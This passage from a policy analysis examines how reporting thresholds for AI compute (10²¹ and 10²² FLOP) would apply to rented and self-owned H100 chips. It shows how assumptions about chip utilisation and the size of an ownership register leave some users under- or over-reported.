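If a self-hosting user rents chips, the cloud provider files the report, but it must estimate compute from chip-hours alone. If the provider assumes the chips run at full speed, an H100 reaches the threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in about 280 hours, which costs $560 at $2 an hour. The same compute bought as tokens costs about $50,000. A threshold meant for substantial businesses would therefore also cover students and small start-ups that rent a single server for a day and a half. Assuming 14% of peak speed would raise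 the figure to 2,000 chip-hours, or $4,000, but customers who trained models at 34% could then use more than twice the threshold without being reported. Rented chips would need a separate, higher threshold, perhaps with a rule that lets customers show from their own logs that they used less compute.

If users own their chips, nobody files a report on their usage. At 14% of peak speed, 28 H100s can reach the large-user threshold of 10²² FLOP in 30 days, so a company with four ordinary servers of its own could be a large user without the regulator's knowledge. The rule could require owners to report their own usage, but a register of everyone with 28 such chips would include a great many companies and universities. A register that started at 1,000 chips would be easier to run, but an owner just below that size could use almost 36 times the large-user threshold every month without filing a report.
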